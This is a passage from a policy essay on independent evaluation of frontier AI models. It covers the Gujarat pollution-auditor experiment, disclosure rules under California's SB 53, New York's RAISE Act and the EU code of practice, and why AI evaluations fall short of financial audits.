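The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories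 in this group cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a safety evaluation. Still, AI labs could try the same combination. They would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign evaluators at random, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is that few organisations are qualified to test the most advanced models, and random assignment might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills.

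### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US state law on the subject. It applies most strictly to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

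SB 53 does not require a company to use an outside evaluator. A company that does can probably satisfy the law by briefly describing the evaluator's role, and the law does not specifically require it to list evaluations it ended early. A lab that went to three evaluators and relied on the most reassuring one might have to disclose only that outsiders were involved, not how their conclusions differed. It could not, however, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

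New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses a systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. They also agree to give the EU's AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why they used none. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for evaluators to have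 "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

| Rule | Does the lab need an outside evaluator? | What must it disclose? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Summaries of its risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Much the same as in California | The public |
| EU code of practice | Usually, for models with systemic risk | Available outside reports, or its reasons for having none | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public |

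All three cover severe risks but not ordinary performance scores. None would have required Meta to disclose its 27 variants on Arena.

The US government also tests models itself. In late 2024 its AI safety institute and Britain's published joint reports on unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The public has learned much less about the tests in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

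Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the government tested under this framework, what it found or whether a lab changed a model as a result. It is reasonable to keep secret the details of an attack that a model helped to carry out, but harder to justify withholding a list of the models tested and the test dates, which would let the public check whether the government had examined a particular model.

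### Why an AI evaluation is not yet an audit

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules and follow separate rules for conducting the audit. When an auditor and a client disagree, both can cite the relevant rule, and a reader of the Form 8-K can form some idea of who is right. AI evaluators have no such settled standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their studies differently, making the results hard to compare.

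Suppose one evaluator finds that a model completes 30% of its hacking tasks, and another, using different tasks, finds 10%. A lab that quotes only the second result may be shopping for a favorable result or may sincerely believe that the first tasks were unrealistic. Readers would learn of the disagreement from a notice that the lab had dropped the first evaluator, but they would have no agreed rule for settling it.

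Some groups have begun to write standards. AEF-1, from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator can cite this clause to refuse a test with clearly inadequate access, but people can still disagree about what is sufficient, and the clause doesn't determine how much danger a given score indicates.

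Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest of their four levels, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and accept that the top two are not yet feasible. If reports carried these grades, readers could at least see when two reassuring conclusions rested on very different amounts of evidence.

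The law also gives financial auditors a stronger position than AI evaluators. Listed companies must have an audit, so a client that dismisses one auditor has to find another. Most AI labs can cancel an outside test and release the model anyway. A US oversight board inspects audit firms and can punish them, and investors can sue them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It could check auditors' independence straight away, but it would struggle to judge the quality of their testing until the field agreed on what a competent test involves.

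An audit opinion covers accounts for a year that has already ended, and those accounts seldom change afterwards, but a lab can change a model the day after an evaluator finishes testing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

Labs and evaluators can disclose who paid for a test, how long it lasted, whether the lab ended it early and who approved the report, even if they don't agree on what makes a model safe. Financial regulators began with similar disclosures, and an evaluator can require these in its next contract.
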